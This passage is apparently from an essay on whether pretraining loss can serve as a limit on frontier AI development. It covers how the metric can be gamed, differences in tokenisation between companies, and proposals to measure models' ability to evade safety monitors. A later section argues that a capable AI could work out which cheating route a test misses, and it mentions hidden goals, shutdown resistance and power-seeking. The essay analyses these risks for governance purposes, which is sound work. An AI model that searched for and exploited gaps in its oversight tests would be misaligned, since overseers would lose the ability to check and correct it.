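The measure does track some progress. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, tested on its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite coming out almost three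 years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

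Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, he argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so it would comply with any limit.

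An auditor would notice that trick. It would be harder to judge a developer that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, since this could be an honest improvement or a way around the limit. Larsen and colleagues think it may be unclear what counts as gaming. Somebody still has to judge whether the number, though exact, means what it used to.

Comparing loss per token between companies has a simpler problem. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.92. If the other splits it into 1,800, its loss per token is 0.67, and it seems to have passed Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number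 of letters instead would fix this, but not the other problems.

Pachocki acknowledged several of these difficulties and never proposed using perplexity alone. Larsen and colleagues support a limit as a first standard that people could amend as they found loopholes. Kaplan would add three measurements: capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second would directly test for something close to what people fear from a misaligned agent.

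Revenue is a cruder proxy than perplexity, but it is harder to fake. To get below $500 million, a company has to give up revenue or commit fraud, whereas according to Kaplan it can make its model's loss figure worse while giving up almost nothing.

### When the system looks for the gap

People who want a definition of agency can fairly say that the perplexity dispute supports them. Wentworth's engineers also had an exact standard, zero correlation, and an adversary got around it. Perplexity was never the kind of concept Wentworth asks for, one that still holds when an adversary tries to get around it.

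They can add that the pressure will get worse. So far it comes from companies, and auditors can read a company's code and question its staff. A far more capable AI could look for the gaps itself. Suppose a test catches 99 out of 100 ways of cheating. A model that picks one at random escapes 1 per cent of the time, but a model that can work out which one the test misses escapes every time. Rough concepts may therefore work well for years and then fail without warning against the first system able to exploit them.

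One answer to *Why do we care about agency for alignment* suggests that all sufficiently powerful systems may eventually look like agents, whatever their builders intended. If so, separate tests for cheating, hidden goals and resistance to shutdown would be detecting different effects of the same property, and training could remove the effects that people test for and leave the rest. Evidence from current models only partly supports this, since self-preservation did not accompany power-seeking in the studies that measured both.

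The argument is strong, and no test on today's models can refute it. But it is an argument for robust concepts, and exactness doesn't guarantee robustness. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an eavesdropper could work out a cipher's secret keys by timing a computer's calculations. The cipher's mathematics was exact, but it didn't cover how long the calculations took. An exact definition of agency could leave a similar gap wherever a real machine differs from the formal one.

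Developers can also try to avoid building a system that searches for gaps until they have tests that would still work on it. The same answer recommends something similar, which is to delay for as long as possible the point at which a system is best understood as an agent. Developers would need a way to predict that point. A rough measure might be enough if it gave false alarms more often than it missed real cases, but they would have to choose it before the system was capable enough to manipulate its results.
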